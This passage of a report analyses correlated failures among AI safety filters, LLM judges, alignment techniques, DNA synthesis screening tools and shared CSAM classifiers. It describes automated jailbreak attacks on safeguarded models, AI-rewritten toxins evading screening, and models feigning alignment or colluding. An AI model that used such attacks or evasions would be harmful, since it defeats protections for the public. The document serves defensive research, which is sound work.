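The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items by chance. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigned to each answer. For yes-or-no decisions, it reduces to error consistency. If two filters have the same miss rate p on harmful requests, then c − e equals 2(P(both miss) − p²) and 1 − e equals 2p(1 − p), so k is exactly the ρ in the formula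 for two layers.

Chen proves that with more than two filters, even the correct ρ for every pair is not enough to determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three filters each miss half of all attacks and any two of them err independently. If the third misses exactly the attacks that the first two both catch or both miss, a quarter of attacks get past all three. If it misses exactly the attacks that only one of the first two catches, no attack gets past all three.

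Chen measured how often 67 language models from 21 providers failed together. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, whereas statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. The result depends on 17 problems, so a few wrong entries in the answer key could change it considerably. But it suggests that language models all fail on the same question more often than pairwise comparisons indicate.

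*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) provides the closest measurement for safeguards. The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and ran automated attacks against each one with 100 harmful requests. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from 0.62, and much of the overlap disappeared once the researchers accounted for how easily the model complied with each request. The attack adapted its wording to each safeguard, so 0.62 is not the ρ for a single prompt that faces two layers. More attacks got through the whole stack than the separately measured miss rates implied.

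### Judges that share the errors they are checking

Developers often use one language model to grade another, including when they test safeguards. Errors shared by the two models then go undetected. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each provider or architecture as a judge and marked other models' answers correct when they matched the judge's. This method overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same provider or family, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of models better than the judge, because their correct answers were marked wrong when the judge had answered incorrectly.

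Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges assessed free-text answers without an answer key. They had nine judges assess 39 models on difficult questions, and measured similarity using the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of those questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

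Choosing a judge from another company may not remove this bias for long. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend. This contrasts with Alotaibi and Ahmed's result for safeguards. All these comparisons used multiple-choice questions, and they show an association rather than a cause.

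If a developer uses a language model to label a collection of jailbreaks and a similar model to check the filter trained on those labels, both models may mislabel the same harmful request as harmless. The filter then learns the error, and the test counts it as a success. People could find at least some of these errors by checking a random sample of the labels, including those for requests that both models passed.

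### Whether the models' bias reaches people

Human review would help less if people picked up the models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this among forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made forecasts for 568 questions whose outcomes were known, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. With errors this correlated, averaging the three forecasts removes only about 15% of the error variance, compared with two thirds if the errors were independent. Part of the correlation is unavoidable because an event that nobody could foresee surprises every forecaster.

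Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the true outcomes. After adjusting for that, Spiro found no detectable influence from the models. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. A busy content reviewer who sees a model's verdict first might defer to it more often.

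Before ChatGPT was released, people overestimated the probability of events in much the same subject areas as language models later did. The correlation was 0.87, but with only five areas it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Spiro infers that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. If so, a human reviewer may share some of a filter's blind spots without ever having used a language model.

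### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Correlated failure also matters for the training methods meant to make AI systems safe in the first place. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether several such techniques would provide defence in depth. They listed seven conditions that might make a technique fail:

- Developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety, for instance in lost performance.
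- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to feign good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour elsewhere.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- A model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

For each of the 49 combinations, they reasoned from the literature whether the condition could defeat the technique. The table counts their verdicts.

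| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better-rated ones | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system gives the ratings, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor | 6 |
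| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter internal activations linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, which then learn from the combined result | 2 |

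The first three techniques in the table are the easiest to add to current training, but they have almost the same weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical weaknesses, and human feedback differs only in that collusion between AI systems does not affect it. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since the only condition that could clearly defeat both is dangerous generalisation, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

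Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their verdicts are judgements rather than measurements. Their text and table disagree in places. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as prone to neither. Knowing that two techniques share a weakness also isn't enough to work out how often they fail together, because the same condition may cause each to fail with a very different probability. Researchers can use the analysis to choose which combinations to test, but not to set a value for ρ.

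Goel and colleagues mention a case in which experiments did reveal an overlap between two safety methods. Researchers had proposed unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, to complement training the model to refuse. Later work found that the two methods had similar effects on the model's behaviour.

### Developers that build alone from similar data

A developer that writes its own filter avoids inheriting another company's bugs, but it may still use the same public text and published attacks, and a similar base model. Ghanem points out that different vendors usually use different training procedures, but their underlying public data typically overlap. Failures at two separate companies can therefore still be statistically correlated.

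The earlier example with easy and hard requests shows how much this could matter. Suppose four developers each have a separate filter with those miss rates.

| What happens to a harmful request | Independent filters | Separate filters, same hard requests | One common filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets through at one developer or more | 0.185 | 0.123 | 0.05 |
| Gets through at all four | 0.00000625 | 0.0028 | 0.05 |

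An attacker who tries every developer now gains less from their separate filters, so a common filter would reduce his chance of success by a factor of 2.5 instead of almost four. The chance that all four filters miss the same request is about 450 times what it would be if they failed independently, but still about one eighteenth of the chance with a common filter. Separate filters therefore keep a real advantage in this example, but a developer that assumed independence would greatly overestimate it. The split between easy and hard requests is invented, and none of these studies measured the leading developers' production filters, so it is unknown where those filters fall between independent and identical failures.

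Separate companies may also turn away the same legitimate users. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. With 20 employers, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, just as some requests should be refused everywhere.

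Developers could find out how independent their filters are without sharing them. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks, a common test of 1,000 harmful requests should produce two or three joint misses if the filters fail independently, and about 31 if their failures are correlated at ρ = 0.6. That difference is too large to be chance. The developers would have to compare lists of the requests each filter missed. Because those lists contain working attacks, the developers might prefer to give them to a trusted third party that reports only the overlap. The test should include new kinds of attack, because filters trained on the same published jailbreaks could look equally strong on those and fail together on everything else.

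If the models' failures overlap heavily, new data or a different kind of filter is more likely to reduce the overlap than retraining on the same data. Developers can also learn more from each other when they are dissimilar. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two had made different mistakes before training.

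## A weakness common to gene synthesis screening tools

Companies that make custom DNA check each order with screening software. In 2023, scientists at Microsoft found that tools built separately by several developers missed the same kind of dangerous order. By the following summer, competing companies had worked together confidentially to fix most of the weakness.

### Why DNA companies check orders

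A biologist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a company, which ships it within days. The same service could supply the gene for a toxin or part of a virus. The order is a good point at which to stop a harmful design, because the design can't hurt anyone while it exists only on a computer. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, said in a Microsoft Research podcast that since at least 2010 the industry has recognised a responsibility to check both the customer and the sequence.

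Screening software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes. Governments do not organise their lists of dangerous agents by genetic sequence. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries, therefore curates a shared sequence database, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. In 2025 the IGSC set up a separate body to draw up a list of sequences that every screening system should catch.

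### What the four tools missed

While preparing a case study for a workshop in autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and the protein engineer Bruce Wittmann found that AI tools for protein design could rewrite a known toxin so that screening software no longer recognised it, although the new version might still be toxic. Two large DNA makers, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran thousands of rewritten versions through their screening software, which failed to flag them. Jake Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, tried 10,000 versions on his own tool and told The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, that it caught almost nothing.

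In the full study, published in Science in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues tested four screening tools on rewritten versions of 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports roughly 76,000 versions. The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the rewritten ones. Before the repair, one tool flagged only about 23% of the rewritten versions, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Others did better, so several tools shared the weakness to different degrees.

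After the repair, the tools detected an average of 72% of all rewritten versions, and 97% of those that computer predictions rated as more likely to work. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues had reported the 97% figure in an earlier account of the project, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The 3% that the tools missed in this group matters more than the 28% they missed overall, because a protein that doesn't work is no danger as a toxin. However, the 3% figure is only as reliable as the predictions of which versions would work.

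An average of 3% also doesn't show how much the tools' remaining misses overlap, so a supplier can't use it to work out how much they would gain by running two tools.

### How the news and the repair spread

Horvitz contacted Twist's chief executive, who put him in touch with Diggans. The Microsoft researchers then showed a draft to a few trusted contacts, some in government. At the workshop in October 2023, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised Horvitz not to distribute the draft, The Tech reported. A White House biosecurity official called the finding the field's first "zero day", the cybersecurity term for a flaw defenders do not yet know about.

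Horvitz asked Microsoft's security staff how software companies handle such flaws, and the researchers formed a small emergency response team on that model. It included people from DNA makers, developers of screening software and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. In deciding whom it could safely tell, the team reasoned that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough to be included.

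Wittmann said that the major screening platforms had a repair within a week or two. That repair had been shown to work on only one toxin, so the team expanded the test to others. The researchers worked confidentially with their partners for ten months to develop the tests and repairs, according to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, and the whole project stayed confidential for longer. The developers each updated their own tools instead of installing a common patch, which avoided the risk of one faulty update reaching everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's did.

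In about July 2024, the team told the IGSC's members about the flaw, explained the repair and directed them to the updated software. Diggans, who chairs the consortium's board, recalled that members were comforted that a solution was already available when they heard of the problem. The public learned of the flaw only in December 2024, when the team released a first paper that omitted the sensitive details.

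Accounts differ on whether every developer made the repair. eWeek reported that "most vendors" issued upgrades, which suggests that at least one did not. Wittmann spoke of all the major platforms, and a follow-up study by the same team describes all four tools as repaired. None of these accounts names a developer that declined. Microsoft Research says companies have adopted the repairs globally but doesn't say how many DNA suppliers now use them.

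### Who may see the test data

The team spent far longer deciding what to publish than making the first repair. Some experts wanted full disclosure so that other people could check the work and build better defences, while others feared the details would help an attacker. When the team submitted its paper to Science, the reviewers asked for some of the withheld material.

The researchers and IBBIS settled on controlled access. For each kind of material, they asked whether publishing it would make harm easier than it already was with public tools. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS described three tiers of restricted material:

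- The rewritten protein sequences, which might save an attacker some work.
- The same sequences with a record of whether the screening tools had flagged them, which might save more.
- The code, which would spare an attacker from building the whole system.

Applicants give their identity, affiliation and reason for wanting the data. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign agreements with confidentiality terms. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why and lets them respond. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme indefinitely.

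This let the team restore much of the information it had left out of the 2024 paper. Alexanian said protein designers who had read earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity found this one more convincing because it contained data. AI developers would have to compare lists of missed attacks to find their common gaps, and those lists resemble the second tier.

The published results identify the tools only by number, so an attacker can't use them to find the weakest, but a DNA company can't use them to choose which tool to buy either. One of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 is to preserve similar uncertainty about suppliers, because a bad actor who knew which ones were lax could go straight to them (Monrad et al., 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

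### A harder test in 2026

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, published in July 2026, the team (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues) tested the four repaired tools on short pieces of the rewritten sequences. Two tools detected the pieces reliably without further changes, a third missed too many, and the fourth raised too many false alarms. Upgraded versions of the last two did better. Some of the upgrades existed before the test, and the developers made others in response to it.

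The researchers drew the 5,505 dangerous sequences in this test from originals and from rewritten versions that at least three of the four tools had already detected when intact. This was a sensible way to check whether cutting up a sequence hides it, but it excluded rewritten versions that two or more tools still missed. The good results are therefore weak evidence about whether the tools still share a blind spot.

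Nobody made the rewritten toxins in either study, and how many would work is unknown. Results from a separate laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggest that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the repaired software. Wittmann and colleagues nevertheless expect the current kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. Diggans pointed out in 2025 that the tools used in the project were already two years old, and he wanted someone to repeat the study every six months.

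These studies tested software, but a supplier also has to act on what the software flags. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST ordered DNA containing viral sequences from one supplier, which flagged the order and put NIST through further customer checks. NIST then placed the same order with other suppliers and found that their ordering processes differed.

### A common method and a common channel

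The tools failed together because they all screened for similarity to known sequences, much as programmers working independently in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes. The tools' reference data also overlapped, since governments regulate many of the same toxins and pathogens and the industry curates a common database. But the method probably mattered more, because the rewritten versions were new, and a tool with an entirely different list of natural toxins would also have had trouble recognising them.

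The industry had met a similar problem before. Some companies once screened orders by comparing only the DNA with known sequences. When biologists began routinely rewriting DNA to make proteins more efficiently, these companies also had to compare the proteins it encoded. This closed a gap these companies shared, but their screening still relied on similarity to known sequences.

A supplier worried about its tools failing together would therefore gain more from a tool that works on a different principle than from another of the same kind. *Beyond sequence similarity*, from May 2026, proposes software that predicts what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. No such tool is ready for routine use, according to Wittmann and colleagues' July paper, so suppliers could not have bought one in 2023.

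The IGSC's members compete for customers, but they had worked together on screening for more than a decade, so the response team could give them the warning and the repair together. The similarity of the tools probably helped too. Because the tools failed for the same reason, several developers could use one collection of test sequences to see what to fix. If each tool had had a different flaw, the team would have needed a separate investigation for each, although an attacker would also have had to find a different way past each tool.

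The channel helped only after someone found the flaw, and the people who found it came from a software company outside the DNA synthesis industry. The channel also reached the consortium's members first. A supplier outside the consortium could get the updated software but had to hear about the problem some other way. The leading AI developers have a comparable channel in the Frontier Model Forum.

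### One list for federally funded research

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) described most DNA screening as still voluntary and uneven. That month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in support of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

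A policy the White House issued on 5 November will require life scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the laboratory machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening systems that NIST has verified, check their customers and report suspicious orders. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and researchers who break the rules can lose funding for up to five years, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains.

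The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the requirement. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall noted that the policy also leaves out DNA-making machines already in use, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Science. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may still adopt American rules to keep access to the American market.

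NIST will maintain a list of dangerous sequences and an algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. This should raise the standard at weak suppliers, but if the list omits a dangerous sequence, every verified system that relies on the list may miss orders for that sequence. NIST will also attack screening systems and suppliers to test them. These tests could reveal such gaps if they include dangerous sequences that are not on the list. The policy makes all of the agency's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

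## Safety classifiers already shared between AI developers

The gene synthesis tools were separate products with the same weakness, whereas in child safety several companies use the same product. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, supplies detection software to many companies, and in November 2026 OpenAI began offering its own classifier free to organisations it approves. Developers also publish guard models, which other companies download and run themselves.

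### Why developers use someone else's CSAM classifier

Possessing or creating CSAM is illegal in the United States. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that, because of this law, developers may not test their models with such material, even if it is simulated. A developer therefore cannot collect examples, train a classifier on them and see what it misses. It needs either a partner that can legally hold the images or a finished classifier from someone who had such a partner.

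Thorn's product, Safer, combines hash matching with classifiers, and Thorn offers it to AI developers for checking training data, users' inputs and models' outputs (Thorn, 2025). In September 2025 OpenAI was running Thorn's classifier on uploads. Some users had uploaded abuse images and asked ChatGPT to describe them in detail. Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* lists Stability AI, which makes image generators, as a Safer customer, though Stability AI may use the hash matching, the classifier or both. The video-generation company Runway combines hash databases with a CSAM classifier, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

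OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for outside developers, recommends four technologies for matching known images but only two suppliers of classifiers for new ones, Thorn and Google.

### How OpenAI built and released its classifier

The classifier that OpenAI released on 16 November 2026 estimates how likely an image is to be CSAM. It also gives a separate signal for whether the material may be AI-generated, which OpenAI calls a first for a widely available tool, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The second signal could help investigators decide which images may show a real child they need to find.

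The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material, helped OpenAI design, train and evaluate the classifier. Through the partnership, OpenAI had controlled access to data from past cases.

OpenAI runs the classifier on its own servers, and approved organisations use it for free. To qualify, an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report abuse to NCMEC, which many small companies cannot do. ROOST, which develops free safety software, offers them Coop, a program with review queues, records, appeals and a built-in connection to NCMEC. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), Coop is the only free tool that handles both review and reporting. The Tech Coalition, a child safety alliance of 60 companies, is also helping to share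 access.

According to ROOST, a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. If one of those providers has no classifier, adopting OpenAI's can only add detections, even if it misses some material. Correlation becomes a problem when a company replaces a different classifier with OpenAI's because OpenAI's is free.

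### What the evaluations measured

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 of them were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200. The share of correct flags would rise from 20% to 38%, which fits OpenAI's estimate that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the old one.

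Two tools can find the same number of abusive images without finding the same ones. If each found 200 but only 150 were found by both, a company that ran both tools would find 250, and one that switched tools would lose 50 detections and gain 50 others. OpenAI's estimate doesn't show whether the tools found the same images or how many abusive images both missed.

Three early partners measured different things, so their results can't be combined into a single accuracy figure. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The first two results describe what happened after a flag, while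 SafetyKit's is a detection rate for one kind of material.

A company also can't assume that its own results will match a published figure. In the model card, which describes how the model was built and tested, OpenAI explains why the share of flags that are correct can differ greatly between a test set and real traffic. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If half the images in a test set are abusive, 99.9% of its flags are correct. On a service where one upload in 100,000 is abusive, fewer than 1% are correct, because harmless images vastly outnumber abusive ones. Although the classifier's error rates are the same in both cases, reviewers on the service have to check far more flagged images for each abusive one they find.

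### How one classifier's gap reaches every user

OpenAI (2026) also reports results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, two and a half to four times the miss rate for the other groups. It also did worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested it on video.

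Rodriguez and colleagues note that American racial categories don't measure people's appearance, and that the figures apply to real cases only if the test images resemble those cases. Other companies publish no model cards for their classifiers, so it is impossible to know whether those classifiers do better.

When many platforms use one hosted classifier, an image gets the same score on all of them. Suppose someone posts a new abuse image on four platforms. The table gives the chance that at least one platform detects it, if every classifier is as accurate as OpenAI's and all four platforms use the same threshold.

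| | One common classifier | Four independent classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Image tagged as Black | 61.3% | 97.8% |
| Image from the group with the next-lowest rate | 84.5% | 99.9% |

The difference between the groups is 23 percentage points with a common classifier and about 2 with independent classifiers, although each independent classifier is as biased as the common one.

When one platform finds and reports an image, NCMEC can add the image's hash to its list of known material, so a single detection can help every platform that uses the list recognise copies. If the platforms share a classifier that misses the image, it may never be added to the list unless a person reports it.

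The table probably overstates the benefit of using different classifiers, since others may have the same gap. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* reports that University of Bristol researchers found that CSAM detection tools frequently perform worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar biases in other child-safety classifiers, but they think classifiers trained on other data, such as the British police's image database, likely perform quite differently. A platform looking for a second classifier would benefit from asking what data it was trained on.

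### What thresholds, reviewers and second methods can fix

An organisation that lowers its threshold catches more abusive images from every group, including groups whose abusive images the classifier tends to score too low. But if the classifier gives an abusive image a very low score, no practical threshold will catch it.

Human review mainly corrects false alarms. At OpenAI, for instance, expert reviewers see content only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse, so they don't see what it misses. Checking a random sample of unflagged images would hardly help. If one upload in 100,000 is abusive and the classifier misses a tenth of those, a reviewer would have to look at about a million images to find one miss.

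A second method is more useful, especially if it does not depend on how the picture looks. OpenAI's guide suggests using text signals, detecting keywords, blocking web addresses and giving users a visible way to report abuse. User reports can reveal images that every classifier scored too low. Coop also supports hash matching and Google's classifier, so even a small organisation can run two classifiers from different companies.

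To reduce its misses, the organisation has to review everything that either classifier flags. If it acts only when both agree, perhaps to save reviewers' time, its detection rate may be lower than it was with one classifier.

### How Lantern shares suspicions about accounts

The Tech Coalition also runs Lantern, through which companies tell one another about suspected child abuse. When a company finds abuse on its own service, it can upload a "signal", such as a username or a web address, which other companies use as a lead. OpenAI joined in November 2026.

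The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* reports 31 member companies, including three financial institutions, and 983,602 signals shared that year. Most signals were web addresses (574,702) or hashes (369,230). The rest were keywords or prompts for generative AI (32,729) and account information (6,941). Companies reported acting against about 31,500 accounts and about 45,000 web addresses and pieces of content, not counting action already taken by the company that shared the signal. Reporting is voluntary, so the real figures may be higher.

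The benefit of sharing is clearest when each company has only part of the evidence. Meta was investigating people who appeared to be trading abuse material and arranging to meet children for money. Using Meta's signals, the payments company Block found 18 connected Cash App accounts. Their transactions would have been hard to recognise as child abuse on their own. Law enforcement later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to several arrests.

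BSR, the consultancy that also assessed GIFCT, warned in its human rights assessment of Lantern that companies might close accounts because of unverified signals, or punish people for conduct on another platform without checking it themselves. Moderation tools also perform worse in some languages and may reflect prejudice against groups such as LGBTQ people and sex workers, and those errors could enter Lantern as signals. A person who lost an account might get no explanation, and so have nothing to appeal against. Now that payment companies take part, someone falsely suspected could also lose access to financial services.

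Lantern's rules are meant to stop companies from copying one another's verdicts the way the antivirus companies did. Lantern does not support automatic enforcement, and a company that receives a signal must review it and may act only if it finds a violation of its own policies. Every signal must carry a tag from a common list, and members complete annual training and a compliance review. When the suspected offender is a child, the company must take extra care to verify the case, and the Tech Coalition limits who receives the signal. Members also agree not to accept contributions from governments and to disclose within 14 days any government request or attempt to gain access, according to BSR.

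In one case, Roblox and Discord found that some of Meta's signals matched accounts they had removed before seeing the signals, so the matches were independent confirmation.

The Tech Coalition's figures can't show how often signals are wrong. Companies removed 44,210 signals in 2025, but they remove signals when a retention period ends as well as when a signal breaks the rules, and the Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each removed signal. Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it, although others can give feedback.

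Most members still look signals up by hand. In 2025, 22 used Lantern's web interface, and only five had connected their own systems to Lantern. The Tech Coalition wants more companies to connect, which would make matching faster but also give reviewers many more matches to check.

AI developers have so far played little part in this exchange. Signals about AI-related abuse material rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025, but all the 2025 signals were web addresses shared by social media companies. The most common were links to services that digitally undress people. The Tech Coalition planned a separate working group for AI companies in 2026.

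### Guard models that anyone can download

A company that downloads a guard model can run it without sending users' messages to the model's maker. Three well-known families of these models come from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Each maker trains one of its own language models to judge whether a message or an answer is harmful, but they define harm differently.

| Guard model | Base model | Training data | Harm categories |
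|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta, 2024) | Llama 3.1 | Meta's models' answers to prompts that Anthropic had published, plus further human and synthetic data | Largely the hazard list of the industry body MLCommons, from violent crime to defamation |
| ShieldGemma (Google, 2024) | Gemma 2 | Largely synthetic text, labelled by people | Sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech |
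| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | gpt-oss | Exercises in applying written policies | None fixed; the user supplies a policy |

Later versions extended two of the families to images. Llama Guard 4 is built on a Llama 4 model and classifies text and images, while ShieldGemma 2 is built on Gemma 3 and classifies images.

The three families have different base models, which gives some reason to expect different errors. But Meta trained Llama Guard partly on a competitor's prompts, so if a company combines it with another classifier trained on the same public collection, the two may share more errors than expected of classifiers from different makers. If a company puts Llama Guard in front of a Llama chat model, both layers may misunderstand the same message because their base models are closely related.

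OpenAI's guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, classifies content under a written policy that its user supplies. It derives from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding consistent judgements on policy-labelling tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. OpenAI can change the written policy in that tool faster than it could retrain a classifier. Two companies can likewise download gpt-oss-safeguard and give it different rules about exploit code, for example. One company may then block a security researcher's request that the other answers. But if the model misinterprets a message in a language it handles poorly, both companies may get the wrong result, however carefully they wrote their policies.

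None of this shows how often two guard models miss the same message, and their separate error rates only limit the possible overlap. Suppose one model misses 10% of harmful messages and another misses 15%. The share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and would be 1.5% if their errors were independent. Overlap also matters for legitimate users. If the models wrongly flag 2% and 3% of harmless messages, a company that blocks whatever either model flags will block between 3% and 5% of harmless messages.

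Researchers who ran the models on the same messages to measure the overlap would have to allow for the models' different definitions of harm. Llama Guard 3 has a category for defamation and ShieldGemma does not, so a defamatory message that ShieldGemma passes may be outside its scope. Counting such messages as misses would make the models look more different than they are. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard would depend on the policy the researchers wrote, so they would need to publish the policy too.

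### When the model underneath changes

Some classifiers take embeddings as input instead of the text itself. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Developers of these classifiers often assume that updating the language model will leave its embeddings much the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues) tested what happens when this assumption fails.

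Researchers slightly shifted a safety classifier's input embeddings, by the equivalent of turning each one about one degree. Before the shift, the classifier scored a random harmful item above a random harmless one about 85% of the time. Afterwards it did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet its average confidence fell by only 14%, and it was highly confident in 72% of its errors. A developer that watched only the confidence scores could easily have missed the failure. Harmful and harmless items were also 20% harder to separate in models trained to follow instructions than in the base models they came from.

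The collapse is surprisingly large for such a small shift, and a real update may change embeddings differently. The experiment also doesn't apply directly to guard models such as Llama Guard, which have their own weights and read the text directly. An update to the chat model may change the kind of answers they receive, but not how they classify a given answer. The danger is greatest for companies that build on the same downloadable language model and share a small classifier trained on its embeddings. If they all upgrade the language model but keep the old classifier, they could lose much of their protection at about the same time.

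Companies can guard against this by testing each new version on a fixed set of labelled examples before upgrading. Users of a hosted classifier need a similar check. If OpenAI released a new version that gave slightly lower scores, a company's existing threshold would miss more images, even though the company's own system hadn't changed.

### The case for model cards and independent benchmarks

OpenAI's model card is the first published for a CSAM classifier, according to ROOST. Safety teams need the information in it to set thresholds, plan human review and choose a second tool that covers the first one's gaps. Rodriguez and colleagues also cite evidence that greater transparency reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition. Their co-author Camille François works at ROOST, which helps distribute the classifier, but the article criticises the racial gap as well as praising OpenAI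 for disclosing it.

A company that publishes its classifier's weaknesses invites criticism and perhaps legal liability, while a rival with a worse classifier can look better by publishing nothing. François and colleagues have called this a "tragedy of first movers". ROOST tries to change the incentive to stay silent by including a model card for every outside classifier it connects to Coop, so users see empty fields if the maker provides no information.

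Publishing model cards for named classifiers could also help attackers pick out the weakest one. The researchers who tested gene synthesis screening withheld the names of the tools for this reason. For child-safety classifiers, the benefit of publishing seems greater than the risk, because a platform that doesn't know about a gap cannot add another method to cover it. Makers could still share the most sensitive details only with organisations they have vetted.

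Model cards from different companies would be hard to compare if each company chose its own test images. OpenAI relied on NCMEC for both training and evaluation data. Any type of abuse that is rare in NCMEC's case files may therefore be missing from both, which would make the reported accuracy too high. OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks. ROOST has begun research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

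Few organisations are allowed to hold the images, so the makers would probably have to bring their classifiers to the data. Researchers could then run the classifiers from Thorn, Google and OpenAI on the same images and publish only the totals. Those totals should include the number of images that both classifiers in each pair missed, broken down by the child's age and other characteristics, to help platforms choose a second classifier. Using material from more than one country's case files would make the benchmark less likely to have the same gaps as the classifiers.

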